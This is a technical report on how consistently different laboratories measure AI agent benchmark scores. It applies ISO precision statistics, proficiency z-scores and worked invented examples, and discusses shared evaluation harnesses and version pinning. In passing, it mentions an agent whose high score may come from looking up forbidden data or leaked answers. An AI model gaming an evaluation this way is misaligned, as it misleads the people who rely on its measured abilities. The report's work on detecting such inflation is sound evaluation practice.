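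ISO asks analysts to check whether precision changes with the mean and suggests four formulas for the relationship. The spread of a percentage tends to peak at 50% and fall on either side, a pattern none of the formulas can describe. Where there is no clear relationship, ISO allows a separate precision figure for each material. An agent trial could likewise report a separate s_r and s_R for each system, preferably for a weak, a middling and a strong one. The 6.3 points estimated here describe a system that scores about 59%, and a laboratory should not apply them to a system that scores 95%.

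### Fixed tasks and tasks taken as a sample

The binomial figure can be correct when used instead to describe how well a single run measures success on the wider class of tasks from which the benchmark's 100 came.

NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), calls success on the listed tasks "benchmark accuracy" and success on the wider class "generalized accuracy". In the invented data, the binomial variance of a single run is 24.2. Chance on fixed tasks accounts for 6.25 of this. The remaining 17.9, equivalent to a standard deviation of 4.2 points, comes from the selection of these 100 tasks rather than 100 others.

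The claim being made determines whether the error margin should include this component. The values in the table are calculated assuming five runs per laboratory and, for simplicity, that each laboratory's effect is the same on every task.

| Claim | Sources of uncertainty | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|
| What laboratory A would average on these tasks | Runs | 1.1 |
| What laboratory A would average on tasks like these | Runs, tasks | 4.4 |
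| What laboratories in general would average on these tasks, from A's results alone | Runs, laboratories | 5.9 |
| The same, from all six laboratories | Runs, laboratories | 2.4 |
| What laboratories in general would average on tasks like these, from all six laboratories | Runs, laboratories, tasks | 4.9 |

Each standard error is the square root of the sum of the variances that apply. For the last row, the six laboratories' means contribute 34.4/6, or 5.7, and the tasks contribute 17.9. Adding laboratories reduces only the laboratory variance, because all laboratories run the same tasks. For the same reason, s_r and s_R do not include the task variance.

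The two claims can lead to different decisions. Laboratories in general would very probably average more than 50% on these 100 tasks. For tasks of this kind, the 95% interval is roughly 49% to 69%, so the same data leave some doubt that the average would exceed 50%. The first calculation suits a rule that lists its tasks, and the second suits a developer's claim that a system can usually fix software faults.

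NIST examined the effect of this choice using data from 22 language models. For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula gave much wider intervals than necessary. For generalized accuracy, the formula was valid, though repeated attempts at each question gave more precise results. Some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider class of questions.

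Treating tasks as a sample also assumes that they were drawn more or less at random from a class that can be described. Benchmark designers often choose tasks because they are interesting, easy to grade or hard for current models. The standard error of 4.9 points does not include the bias from these choices, so the claim about "tasks like these" also depends on a judgment, which cannot be checked with a formula, that the chosen tasks represent the class.

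### The beta-binomial method

ISO 5725 assumes continuous measurements with approximately normal errors, and a single pass-or-fail result meets neither assumption. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Statistical Analysis for Evaluating the Precision of Binary Measurement Methods* (2024), a draft adoption of an ISO technical report, warns that the ISO 5725 series is mathematically unsuitable for such data and introduces five alternatives.

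The ordinary calculation of repeatability and reproducibility is unsuitable when each laboratory's result is a few passes and failures on a single task. It is less of a problem for a score over many tasks, such as 100. ISO allows a test result to be calculated from many observations, and a percentage based on many tasks usually behaves enough like a continuous measurement for the ordinary calculation, unless it is close to 0% or 100%.

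For that case, Takeshita and Suzuki (2020), in *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions*, propose a model with two stages. Each laboratory has its own chance of a positive result, p_i, which comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Given that chance, the laboratory's repeated results behave like tosses of a coin with probability p_i. If L laboratories each make n attempts, the estimates are:

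s_r² = n × (sum of p_i(1 − p_i)) / (L(n − 1))

s_L² = (variance of the p_i) − s_r²/n

In these formulas, p_i is the share of laboratory i's results that were positive. The second line subtracts the part due to chance from the variance of the laboratories' results, as the ordinary calculation does.

In one of their examples, ten laboratories each tested five times for *Listeria*, a bacterium that contaminates food. Eight laboratories detected it every time and two detected it three times out of five. The repeatability variance is 0.060, the between-laboratory variance is 0.016 and the reproducibility variance is 0.076. The corresponding standard deviations are about 24, 13 and 28 percentage points for a single test.

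An organiser could do the same for one agent task. Suppose six laboratories each run the task five times and record 5, 4, 5, 4, 5 and 1 passes. The average pass rate is 80%, s_r² is 0.10 and s_L² is 0.096 − 0.10/5, or 0.076. The between-laboratory standard deviation is therefore about 28 percentage points, mostly because of the last laboratory. Repeating the calculation for each task would identify the tasks on which laboratories disagree, although with five attempts per laboratory many of the estimates would be very rough.

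The reproducibility variance for a single attempt is not very informative, because in this model it always equals p(1 − p), where p is the average chance of success across laboratories. Any two tests with an average of 80% therefore have the same s_R, even if the laboratories agree perfectly on one and differ widely on the other. Takeshita and Suzuki acknowledge this limitation and call it a well-known property of the binomial distribution. For pass-or-fail results on one task, s_L is more informative to publish.

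A benchmark with many different tasks needs another approach. Pooling all 500 rollouts from each laboratory as though they were attempts at one task would treat differences in task difficulty as chance. In the invented trial, an analyst who did this would subtract 4.8 from the variance of the means instead of 1.25, and would get an s_L of 5.4 points instead of 5.8. The error is small only because the laboratories differ so much. If their means had a variance of 4, the ordinary calculation would give an s_L of about 1.7 points, while the pooled version would give a negative variance, which would be read as no difference between laboratories.

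The method is therefore worth using for one task at a time, or for a test that records only whether the agent succeeded, and it requires little more than a spreadsheet.

### A hierarchical logistic model

A hierarchical logistic model uses every rollout and keeps the tasks separate. It describes the chance that an agent succeeds at laboratory i on task t:

log-odds of success = overall level + laboratory_i + task_t + (laboratory by task)_it

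The model treats each of the last three terms as a draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates the variance of each distribution. The log-odds are converted to the probability that a rollout passes, and the outcome is random given that probability, so the model has no separate error term for a rollout.

On the log-odds scale, a single laboratory effect can describe a disadvantage that is large on some tasks and very small on others. For example, an effect of −0.5 lowers a 50% success rate to 38% but a 95% rate only to 92%.

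The laboratory term accounts for a shift that affects all tasks at a laboratory, for example because its provider serves a slightly worse version of the model. The laboratory-by-task term accounts for a task being unusually hard or easy at one laboratory, perhaps because the sandbox there has too little memory for that task. Separating this term from chance requires repeated rollouts of the same task at the same laboratory.

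These task-specific differences can also change the overall score. If each laboratory's success rate on a task is about 20 points above or below the usual rate, independently for each task, its average over 100 tasks will differ from the usual average by about 2 points (20/√100). Running the same tasks more times would not remove this difference, but adding more tasks would reduce it.

*Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki, 2026) shows in a related setting why it helps to separate the two kinds of difference. Five laboratories gave rats several doses of a nanomaterial and measured substances in fluid from their lungs. The laboratories' results for one enzyme differed in both the baseline and how steeply they rose with the dose, while those for total protein differed significantly only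 in the baseline. The researchers suggest that baseline differences may come from sample handling or calibration, so the analysis gives laboratories some idea of what to correct.

They also show that the between-laboratory variance depends on the doses in the study. When laboratories differ in how steeply results rise with dose, a wider range of doses produces a larger variance even if the method is unchanged. An agent benchmark probably behaves similarly. Adding tasks that need a lot of memory could raise s_L even if every laboratory is as careful as before, so an estimate of s_L applies only to the mix of tasks used to calculate it.

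The model treats the laboratories as a sample from a larger group, which is necessary for estimating how much laboratories in general differ. Analysts who care only about the six participants can instead give each one a fixed effect. Takeshita and colleagues point out that this can detect differences between particular laboratories but does not estimate between-laboratory variance as ISO defines it.

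The results are in log-odds, which most readers will find hard to use. The analyst can convert them to percentage points by using the fitted model to simulate many new laboratories running the same 100 tasks. The standard deviation of the laboratories' simulated success rates is s_L, and adding the chance variation of one run gives s_R.

This model takes more work and relies on more assumptions than the other calculations. Keller and colleagues recommend models of this family partly because analysts can check some of those assumptions against the data. In a ring trial, analysts should check the assumption that laboratory-by-task effects follow a normal distribution. If laboratory F's sandbox breaks ten tasks completely and runs the other 90 normally, ten of its effects will be very large and negative, and most of the others will be near zero. The model may then attribute part of the fault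 to a general disadvantage at laboratory F, so the analyst should look at the individual estimates as well as the variances.

The ordinary ISO calculation is enough to estimate s_r and s_R for a trial like the invented one, where every laboratory completed every run and scores were near the middle of the scale. The hierarchical model is worth using when laboratories completed different tasks or different numbers of runs, when scores are close to 0% or 100%, or when the organiser needs to know whether a gap between laboratories affects all tasks or only a few. With six laboratories, the model still estimates the variance of the laboratory term from only six values, but it can estimate the laboratory-by-task variance much more precisely because there are 600 combinations.

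## Judging each laboratory's result and finding the cause of a gap

An s_R of 6.3 points measures the spread of the six laboratories' results, but it does not show whether laboratory F, which averaged 50%, has a problem. In a proficiency test, the organiser judges each laboratory separately. ISO 13528 (ISO, 2015) sets out the calculations. The 2022 edition, *Statistical methods for use in proficiency testing by interlaboratory comparison*, makes only minor changes. Suppose the six invented means came from a proficiency test in which every laboratory tried to measure the success rate of one fixed system.

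### The z-score and its limits

The usual performance score is:

z = (x − x_pt) / σ_pt

Here x is the laboratory's result and x_pt is the assigned value. The divisor σ_pt, the "standard deviation for proficiency assessment", is the acceptable spread of results among laboratories that all work to the required standard.

By convention, a z-score from −2 to 2 is acceptable, one between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and one of 3 or more in either direction calls for corrective action. If a laboratory has no bias and its results vary by exactly σ_pt, about 5% of its scores will fall outside ±2 and about 0.3% outside ±3. Thompson (2006), in a protocol for analytical chemists, therefore advises against giving much weight to an isolated warning. Even if all six laboratories met these conditions, each round would have a 24% chance of producing at least one score outside ±2.

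The median of the six means is 60%, which can serve as the assigned value. The organiser then has to choose σ_pt, preferably based on how people will use the score. Suppose an error of 12 points would lead to bad decisions. ISO divides the maximum permissible error by the action limit of 3 to get σ_pt, which is 4 points here. Laboratory F's z-score is then (50 − 60)/4, or −2.5, so the laboratory should check its procedure.

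The organiser could instead calculate σ_pt from the results. A robust estimate, which a few extreme values hardly affect, is 1.483 times the median distance of the results from their median. The six distances are 2, 5, 2, 3, 6 and 10 points, with a median of 4, so the estimate is 5.9 points.

| Laboratory | Mean score | z if σ_pt is 4 (from the use) | z if σ_pt is 5.9 (from the results) |
|---|---|---|---|
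| A | 62% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| B | 58% | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| C | 66% | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| D | 55% | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| E | 63% | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| F | 50% | −2.5 | −1.7 |

With the second criterion, laboratory F passes without having changed anything.

### Why the results should not set their own criterion

If every laboratory were twice as far from the median, the scores would run from 40% to 72%. The robust spread would also double, so every z-score in the right-hand column would stay the same. Laboratory F would still pass, even though it would be 20 points from the median. With σ_pt fixed at 4 instead, F would get −5.0, D −2.5 and C +3.0.

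ISO warns that a criterion (σ_pt) calculated from the laboratories' results generally fails to detect widespread poor performance. It can also give good laboratories bad scores. If six laboratories agreed to within a point or so, a seventh that was three points away might get an action signal for a difference too small to matter. ISO recommends lower and upper limits on σ_pt when the organiser calculates it from the results.

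If the organiser of a small trial calculates z-scores from the ordinary mean and standard deviation of p results, no z-score can exceed (p − 1)/√p in absolute value. For six laboratories that limit is 2.04, so even a laboratory that scored 0% could not get an action signal, which requires a score of 3. A score of 3 is possible only with at least 11 laboratories.

Using the precision figures from an earlier ring trial avoids this ceiling but not the leniency. ISO's formula for a test with m runs per laboratory is:

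σ_pt = √(s_R² − s_r²(1 − 1/m))

With the invented trial's variances of 39.4 and 6.25 and five runs, this again gives 5.9 points. If an organiser used this figure for the next round, they would be accepting the current level of disagreement as good enough. That may be reasonable in a new field where nobody can do better yet, as long as the report does not describe a passing laboratory as accurate enough for a safety threshold.

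Different users can also need different criteria. AMC, a committee of analytical chemists, suggests that participants rescore their own results when their customers' requirements differ from the scheme's. A buyer choosing between two very different systems might tolerate a σ_pt of 6, which gives laboratory F a score of −1.7, while a regulator who needs a σ_pt of 2 would give it −5.0. The buyer's score happens to match the lenient one in the table, but it is based on what the buyer needs.

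### Allowing for uncertainty

The z-score does not account for uncertainty in the assigned value, which here is the median of six scattered results. ISO estimates the standard uncertainty of a robust consensus as 1.25 times the robust spread divided by the square root of the number of laboratories, which gives 1.25 × 5.9/√6, or 3.0 points. This uncertainty would be negligible only below 0.3 × σ_pt, or 1.2 points. With the same spread, reaching that level would take 39 laboratories.

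The z′ score adds the uncertainty to the divisor:

z′ = (x − x_pt) / √(σ_pt² + u(x_pt)²)

For laboratory F this is −10/√(16 + 9.2), or −1.99, just inside the acceptable range. F's own result helped determine the median, which ISO notes makes such scores slightly too close to zero, so F is a borderline case. F should check its set-up, and nobody should publish a verdict on it from this round alone.

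The zeta score replaces σ_pt with the laboratory's own stated uncertainty, so it tests whether that uncertainty is realistic. If F counts only the variation between its five runs, it will state an uncertainty of 1.1 points and get a zeta score of −3.1. If it includes the ordinary differences between laboratories, it will state 5.9 points and get −1.5. F's result is 50% in both cases, but only the larger uncertainty is credible. A related score, E_n, uses expanded uncertainties, which are usually twice as large, and has a limit of 1 instead of 2.

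For agent evaluations, the plain difference may be the best figure to put first because, according to ISO/IEC, participants understand it most easily. For example, a report can say that laboratory F is 10 points low and the allowance is 12.

### When most laboratories are wrong

All these scores depend on the assigned value, which can be wrong when it comes from a consensus. ISO warns that a consensus may contain a bias from faulty methods in general use, and that its stated uncertainty will not reflect that bias. In the ring trial of porous materials, Bonfiglio and colleagues report that several laboratories set Poisson's ratio to zero for the fibrous materials because that was the usual choice. If an organiser had pooled those values, they would have shown perfect agreement on a quantity that those laboratories had not measured.

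How serious this is for agents depends on what is being measured. ISO considers a consensus particularly useful when the procedure itself defines the quantity, since there may be no better way to measure it. The success rate of a fixed system under a written protocol is close to being such a quantity, so a laboratory whose result is far from the others has probably departed from the protocol. The consensus can still be wrong if all the laboratories share a grading fault, as might have happened with the original CORE-Bench grader.

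Peak ability is much harder to judge. A broken tool, a lost connection or a clumsy prompt can stop a model from performing as well as it can, and few honest mistakes make it better at a task. Most errors therefore lower scores, and the highest score may be the only one that is nearly right. In MiniMax's own test of its M2 model on τ²-bench, dropping the model's earlier reasoning cut its score from 87 to 64. If five of six laboratories tested M2 through an interface that dropped this reasoning, the consensus would be about 64. With a σ_pt of 4, the one laboratory that had set the model up properly would get a z-score of about +5.8 and be told to correct its work.

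The organiser cannot assign the highest score instead, because it may come from luck, a downloaded fix or, as in the flight-delay experiment, forbidden data.

One workable approach is to check the highest score before accepting it. A reviewer reads the successful rollouts for leaked answers, and then a second laboratory reruns the same configuration with the network blocked, on both the original tasks and some newly written ones. If the advantage holds up, the rerun's score becomes the assigned value, because the original score was picked for being the highest and may have been raised by luck. If the advantage disappears when the network is blocked, the agent was probably looking something up, unless the tasks legitimately need the internet.

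Scoring for peak ability should also be one-sided. A laboratory whose result is well below the checked value has under-elicited the model, while a result above that value should trigger another check instead of a failing mark. ISO allows unequal limits where symmetrical ones would pass results that are unfit for use.

### Where else an assigned value can come from

The alternatives to a consensus of all participants cost more or test less. The last column is a proposal for agents.

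| Assigned value | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of participants | Needs no extra runs | Shared faults move it unnoticed | The success rate of a fixed system |
| Consensus of expert laboratories | Experts can catch one another's gross errors | Expensive, and experts are few | Peak ability, after the checks above |
| Known by construction | Independent of anyone's measurement | The item may not behave like a real one | The sandbox, grader and counting |

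Thompson cautions that experts who use a routine procedure will on average do no better than other participants. Experts add value by taking more care, which for agents would mean trying several scaffolds, reading failed rollouts and fixing the problems they find. A model's developer has the most relevant expertise but also an interest in a high score, so it should not be the only expert.

Chemists can make a sample with a known value by adding a measured amount of a substance to a clean material. ISO notes that an added substance is often easier to extract than the same substance occurring naturally, so the test may be too easy. The scripted agent with exactly 60 passes has a similar limitation, because a laboratory could reproduce all 60 and still have a faulty connection to the model.

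When a reliable independent value exists, ISO recommends that the organiser compare it with the consensus and investigate if they differ by more than twice the uncertainty of the difference. Suppose an expert laboratory measures the invented system at 68%, with an uncertainty of 2 points. This differs from the median by 8 points, which is more than twice the uncertainty of √(2² + 3.0²), or 3.6 points, so the organiser should investigate. Either the expert or most of the participants could be biased. If the expert is right, the z′ scores become −4.0 for laboratory F, −2.9 for D and −2.2 for B, showing a problem in half the group that scoring against the consensus had missed.

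### Outliers and when to remove them

One extreme result can distort an estimate of s_R. ISO's precision standard, ISO 5725, offers several checks, and the invented data pass them all.

| Check | What the analyst calculates | Most extreme laboratory | Value | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran | Largest variance between runs, divided by the sum of all six | E | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Grubbs | Distance of the highest or lowest mean from the overall mean, in standard deviations of the means | F | 1.53 | 1.89 |
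| Mandel's h | The same distance, with its sign, for every laboratory | F | −1.53 | ±1.66 |
| Mandel's k | A laboratory's standard deviation between runs, divided by the pooled one | E | 1.17 | 1.48 |

Cochran's test comes first because it checks for a laboratory whose results vary unusually from run to run, which might make its mean unreliable. Grubbs' test then checks for a single outlying mean. If it finds none, a second version tests the two highest or the two lowest means together.

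These outlier tests are weak with six laboratories. If the other five means stayed the same, laboratory F would have to score below about 38% to exceed the 5% limit and below about 25% to exceed the 1% limit. An outlier test shows whether a result is inconsistent with the others, so it cannot replace a z-score, which shows whether the result is close enough for the intended use. Laboratory F got a warning for its z-score even though its result was not an outlier.

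Mandel's h and k statistics are most useful when laboratories test several systems and the values are plotted. If one laboratory's h is negative for every system while the other laboratories' values are all positive, that laboratory probably has a general fault. A very low k also deserves attention, and ISO lists better technique, excessive rounding and incorrect use of the method as possible reasons. For agents, five identical scores might mean that the laboratory replayed stored model responses.

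ISO calls a result between the 5% and 1% limits a "straggler" and a result beyond the 1% limit a statistical outlier. In either case, the analyst looks for a technical error, corrects any mistake in calculation or copying, and discards a result whose error cannot be corrected. If nobody can explain the result, the analyst keeps a straggler but removes an outlier, unless the statistician has a good reason to keep the outlier. The report must list every correction and removal.

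There is usually a good reason to keep an outlier in a small agent trial, because the trial is meant to measure how much competent laboratories differ. Removing the most distant laboratory makes agreement look better. Dropping laboratory F would cut s_R from 6.3 to 4.9 points without bringing any two laboratories closer together. A stricter rule would be to remove a result only when the records show a cause, such as the wrong model, and to publish s_R with and without any unexplained outlier.

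Proficiency tests have different rules because they judge the laboratory. Under Thompson's protocol, participants cannot correct or withdraw a submitted result, because calculating and reporting are part of the work under test. A laboratory that types 26 instead of 62 keeps its bad score, even though the organiser leaves the number out of the consensus. ISO's scoring standard also recommends robust methods over deleting outliers.

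Whoever analyzes the results should plot them before running any statistical test. Two clusters may mean that half the laboratories counted timeouts as failures and the other half retried them. The median would then fall between the clusters and describe neither group, so ISO suggests a separate assigned value for each.

### Tracing a gap between two laboratories

A z-score can show that something may be wrong, but finding the cause requires checking the records. The order proposed below starts with the checks that take the least effort. The institutes that resolved their GSM8K gap used some of the same steps, sharing code and reading transcripts together.

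Laboratories C and F scored 66% and 50% on the same system, or 330 and 250 passes out of 500 rollouts each. The 16-point gap is just within the reproducibility limit for means of five runs, but it still has causes. Suppose the two laboratories trace the gap as follows.

| Step | What they find | C | F | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | | 66.0% | 50.0% | 16.0 points |
| Compare task lists and versions | Four tasks differ, so both drop them | 65.0% | 51.5% | 13.5 points |
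| Exchange and regrade rollouts | F's grader rejects some correct answers | 65.0% | 55.4% | 9.6 points |
| Count errors and timeouts | 48 of F's rollouts lost their connection | 65.0% | 61.3% | 3.8 points |
| Read rollouts, then swap a component | F's sandbox has too little memory for three tasks | 65.0% | 64.2% | 0.8 points |

**Task lists and versions.** Comparing checksums shows that laboratory C ran repaired versions of four tasks. On those tasks, C passed 18 of 20 rollouts and F passed 3. Dropping them narrows the gap by only 2.5 points, so the different versions explain only part of it.

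**Regrading.** Each laboratory grades the other's saved rollouts on the remaining 96 tasks:

| | C's grader | F's grader |
|---|---|---|
| C's rollouts | 312 passes | 293 passes |
| F's rollouts | 266 passes | 247 passes |

F's grader passes 19 fewer rollouts from each laboratory than C's, which accounts for 4 points of the gap. With either grader, C's rollouts still have 46 more passes, so the rest of the gap arose while the agents were running. The table can't show which grader is right, so someone has to read the 38 disputed rollouts. In this case, F's grader was rejecting correct files that ended with a blank line.

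**Errors and timeouts.** In 48 of F's rollouts the connection to the model failed, and F counted them as failures. C had none because its software retries. When F reran those 48 with retries switched on, 28 passed, which raised its score to 61.3%. Excluding the 48 would have given a similar score, 61.6%, so the connection errors probably occurred more or less at random. A much lower score after the rerun would have suggested that they occurred mainly on hard tasks. If both laboratories had lost similar numbers of rollouts to connection errors, they could have ruled out this explanation for the gap.

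C now leads by 18 passes. It passed all 15 rollouts across three tasks where F passed none, while the other 93 tasks differ by only three passes in total. In F's rollouts on the three tasks, the system repeatedly killed the agent's program for using too much memory. These failures did not appear in the error count because the agents carried on and the rollouts ended normally. The pattern of losses across tasks can help narrow down the cause. Small losses spread over many tasks would have pointed to the model access, for example a provider serving a less precise version of the model.

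Laboratory F reruns the three tasks with its old limit of four gigabytes and with Laboratory C's limit of eight, changing nothing else. It passes 1 of 15 rollouts with the old limit and 14 of 15 with the new one. The remaining gap of 0.8 points is well within the range expected from chance.

F needed to rerun the old setting as well. An agent will usually do better the next time on tasks chosen because it failed them, since some of the failures were bad luck. Without that rerun, F might have credited the extra memory with this improvement.

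The two laboratories may still share a fault, so C's score deserved the same checks as F's even though it was higher.

### When swapping one component misleads

Sometimes two settings cause a failure only in combination. Suppose some tasks take the agent 12 minutes with a fast provider and 25 minutes with a slow one. Laboratory F has the slow provider and a 15-minute limit, while Laboratory C has the fast provider and a 30-minute limit.

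| | 30-minute limit | 15-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fast provider | 65% | 65% |
| Slow provider | 65% | 55% |

F's score rises by 10 points if it either switches to the fast provider or extends the time limit. These effects add up to 20 points, but the gap is only 10. If C tries F's two settings one at a time, its score doesn't change, and C may conclude that both are harmless. Only running all four combinations reveals that the tasks fail when the provider is slow and the limit is short.

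Testing every combination of five components with two versions each would take 32 runs of the evaluation, more than laboratories can usually manage. They can limit the work by swapping each component twice, once starting from C's set-up and once from F's. If a component has the same effect both times, there is no sign that its effect depends on the other components. If the effects differ, the laboratories should run the combinations of the components that the rollouts point to.

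Scores also vary by chance. Given the repeatability limits calculated earlier, one run before a swap and one after can easily miss a 4-point effect, so the laboratories need several runs under each setting. A laboratory can save compute by rerunning only the affected tasks, as long as it reruns them under both settings.

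## Reducing the spread with shared tools, fixed versions and fuller records

Laboratories C and F had to trace the causes of their 16-point gap after both had published. Using the same software and task versions would have prevented some of the gap, and better records would have made the rest quicker to trace.

### Shared evaluation harnesses

Many laboratories could share an evaluation harness such as Inspect, developed by the UK AI Security Institute with Meridian Labs, or Harbor, from the team behind Terminal-Bench. Both separate the tasks, scaffold, sandbox and grader, so a laboratory can replace one without rewriting the others.

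| Part | Name in Inspect | Name in Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Dataset, made up of samples | Dataset, made up of tasks |
| Scaffold | Solver | Agent |
| Sandbox | Sandbox | Container environment |
| Grader | Scorer | Test script |

In Harbor's format, the parking-fee task would be a folder containing the instruction, a file that defines the container and a test script. The script would run the twelve hidden tests and write the result to a file as a number. Every laboratory that downloads the folder gets the same instruction and grader, and can try any scaffold on the task. The folder does not depend on Harbor, so other evaluation harnesses can use it too.

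Sharing a tool removes the differences that arise when each laboratory writes its own code to launch, grade and count rollouts. Those differences can be large. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that different evaluation harnesses produced published scores of 63.7% and 48.8% for LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

In the same paper, the researchers reran three models on 14 benchmarks in HELM, a shared evaluation package, and compared each answer's score with the official one. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes the match as good overall, with exceptions. On one benchmark, the same procedure selected different examples because data-processing software had changed the row order. On another, the official records for one family of models contained only empty responses, while the rerun produced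 text. These benchmarks need only one response per question, and there appear to be no comparable figures for agents.

Two people who run the same task in Inspect can still make many different choices. According to the reference pages for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai*, the software package itself, a user can replace the scaffold and the sandbox, and set the temperature, the reasoning effort and limits on messages, turns, tokens, time and cost. Several less obvious settings could also shift a score:

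- One setting controls whether the model's earlier reasoning goes back to it with each request, which made a large difference in MiniMax's test of its own model.
- A user can name fallback models for Claude, which answer when its safety filters refuse a request. Some rollouts may then be partly the work of another model.
- By default, an error in one rollout stops the whole evaluation. A user who turns this off has to decide whether to retry failed rollouts and whether to score them.
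- In Inspect's own example of a hacking task, the agent may submit up to three answers. An agent with an independent 50% chance on each submission would score 50% with one and 87.5% with three.

When a language model does the grading, Inspect uses the model under test by default, so a laboratory that compares two models without changing this setting has each model grade its own work.

Harbor users choose the scaffold, the model and the company that hosts the sandboxes. If they leave out a reasoning setting, the scaffold's default applies. For scaffolds that Harbor fetches from one public registry, users get the latest release if they leave out the version number, so the same command may run different software a month later.

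Moving a task between the two tools can also change it. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes software for running Harbor tasks inside Inspect. The software does not apply the task's time limit for the agent, so the user has to set one. This could change scores a great deal, given how much time limits affected them on Terminal-Bench.

The version of the tool also matters. The UK AI Security Institute's list of recent fixes to Inspect includes one for long Gemini responses that were cut off at an output cap and one for a limit that wrongly ended rollouts. Two laboratories that both report using "Inspect" without a version number may have run software that behaves differently.

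### Version numbers and pinned containers

Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has used three-part version numbers that show what to do with old results.

| Part that changes | Examples of changes | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| First, as in 4.0.0 to 5.0.0 | New tasks, corrected instructions, different memory or time limits | Rerun the agents |
| Second, as in 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | Relaxing a grader that is too strict, closing a loophole | Regrade the saved rollouts |
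| Third, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation, repairs to an unreliable reference solution, fixing the version of a dependency | Reuse the scores |

The system prevents people from comparing scores on different tasks as though the tasks were the same. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because solutions had become public. It also gave every task new resource limits, so all earlier evaluations needed to be rerun.

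The repairs that produced Terminal-Bench 2.1 included changes to resource limits, so the new rule would have made it version 3.0. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points from the previous version to 2.1. A reader who took "2.1" for a minor correction could easily have credited that gain to a better agent.

Regrading is much cheaper than rerunning, but it works only if the laboratory kept its rollouts and whatever the grader needs to examine. It can also go wrong, as it did when Liu regraded τ²-bench's telephone-support tasks. A laboratory should therefore first regrade a few rollouts with known outcomes.

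Reuse is the least certain category. Terminal-Bench counts fixing a dependency's version as reuse, which is safe if earlier runs used the same version. If the dependency had already changed, some old scores came from a slightly different task. Dependency changes were common among the tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired.

Pinning a container protects against many of these changes. A container image usually has a tag, such as "latest", which its owner can move to a different image at any time. It also has a digest, a checksum of its contents, so two laboratories that download an image by its digest get the same files. A build recipe offers less protection because it may fetch newer packages each time someone runs it.

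A digest doesn't keep constant what the agent downloads during a run, how strictly the machine enforces its memory limit, or the model. The evidence for pinning is also indirect. Changed packages have broken tasks, and pinning would have kept the old packages, but nobody seems to have measured how much it reduces the differences between laboratories' scores.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Shared tools can make every laboratory wrong in the same way. Suppose eight laboratories test a Gemini model with a release of Inspect that cuts off the model's long responses. All eight scores will be too low by about the same amount, so the ring trial will produce a small s_R. If four of the laboratories had used other software, s_R would have been larger, but the disagreement would have exposed the fault.

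A shared scaffold can also favour some models. The nine OpenAI and Claude entries compared earlier on SWE-bench Verified Mini all scored between 44% and 54% in SWE-Agent, but in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's generalist scaffold, every Claude entry scored at least twice as high as any OpenAI entry. If all laboratories had used the generalist scaffold, they would have agreed that these Claude models were far better at repairing software.

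Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept a single fixed scaffold as one valid way to compare models, but they point out that any standard scaffold contains design choices that suit some models better than others. They therefore ask laboratories to disclose which scaffold they use rather than all use the same one. A comparison of models should either hold the scaffold fixed or vary it deliberately and report how much the scores change.

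Zhu and colleagues defend standardisation by comparing it to a wind tunnel. Engineers compare wing shapes at a fixed air density, temperature and speed, rather than on different aircraft in different weather, and accept that the tunnel does not reproduce real flight. The proposal would fix how a scaffold stores memory and calls tools, but let benchmarks keep their own tasks and companies build products however they like.

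The comparison between a fixed scaffold and a wind tunnel is only partly convincing, because a model may do better in a scaffold it was trained with, while a wing gains no such advantage in its manufacturer's tunnel. A fixed scaffold is therefore a weaker basis for ranking models, but it is still the right choice for checking whether laboratories agree, since that involves only one system.

The best compromise is probably to standardise most of the work and keep a few independent implementations as a check. In a trial with eight laboratories, for example, six could use the shared tool and two could write their own launcher and grader from the written protocol. This was part of the reason Korea and Singapore built their software separately.

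Average scores from two independent implementations are not enough to reveal small faults. If their results vary as much as those in the invented ring trial, with an s_L of 5.8 points, the mean of the two has a standard error of 4.1 points. A shared fault would have to lower scores by more than about 8 points to be detectable. Comparing individual tasks is more sensitive. If both independent laboratories repeatedly pass a task that all six others fail, someone should read those rollouts even when the averages are close.

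The second implementation also has to be independent of the first in the parts being checked. Running a Harbor task in Inspect changes the launcher, but the task's own test script still does the grading, so a script that rejects correct answers will reject them in both tools. Checking the tasks themselves can help. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to search individual tasks for hidden dependencies, missing instructions and weak grading.

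### What published records leave out

Fuller records help readers recognise when two scores come from different tests, and help laboratories find out why scores differ when they should have matched. They do not bring scores closer together by themselves.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two published SWE-bench Verified scores that differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code but still couldn't tell which score to cite. They then examined eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, static ones. They scored each paper on five kinds of information, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none.

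| Information | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Scaffold, stopping rules and container | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each kind of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave the digest of a container image, and none reported what its runs cost.

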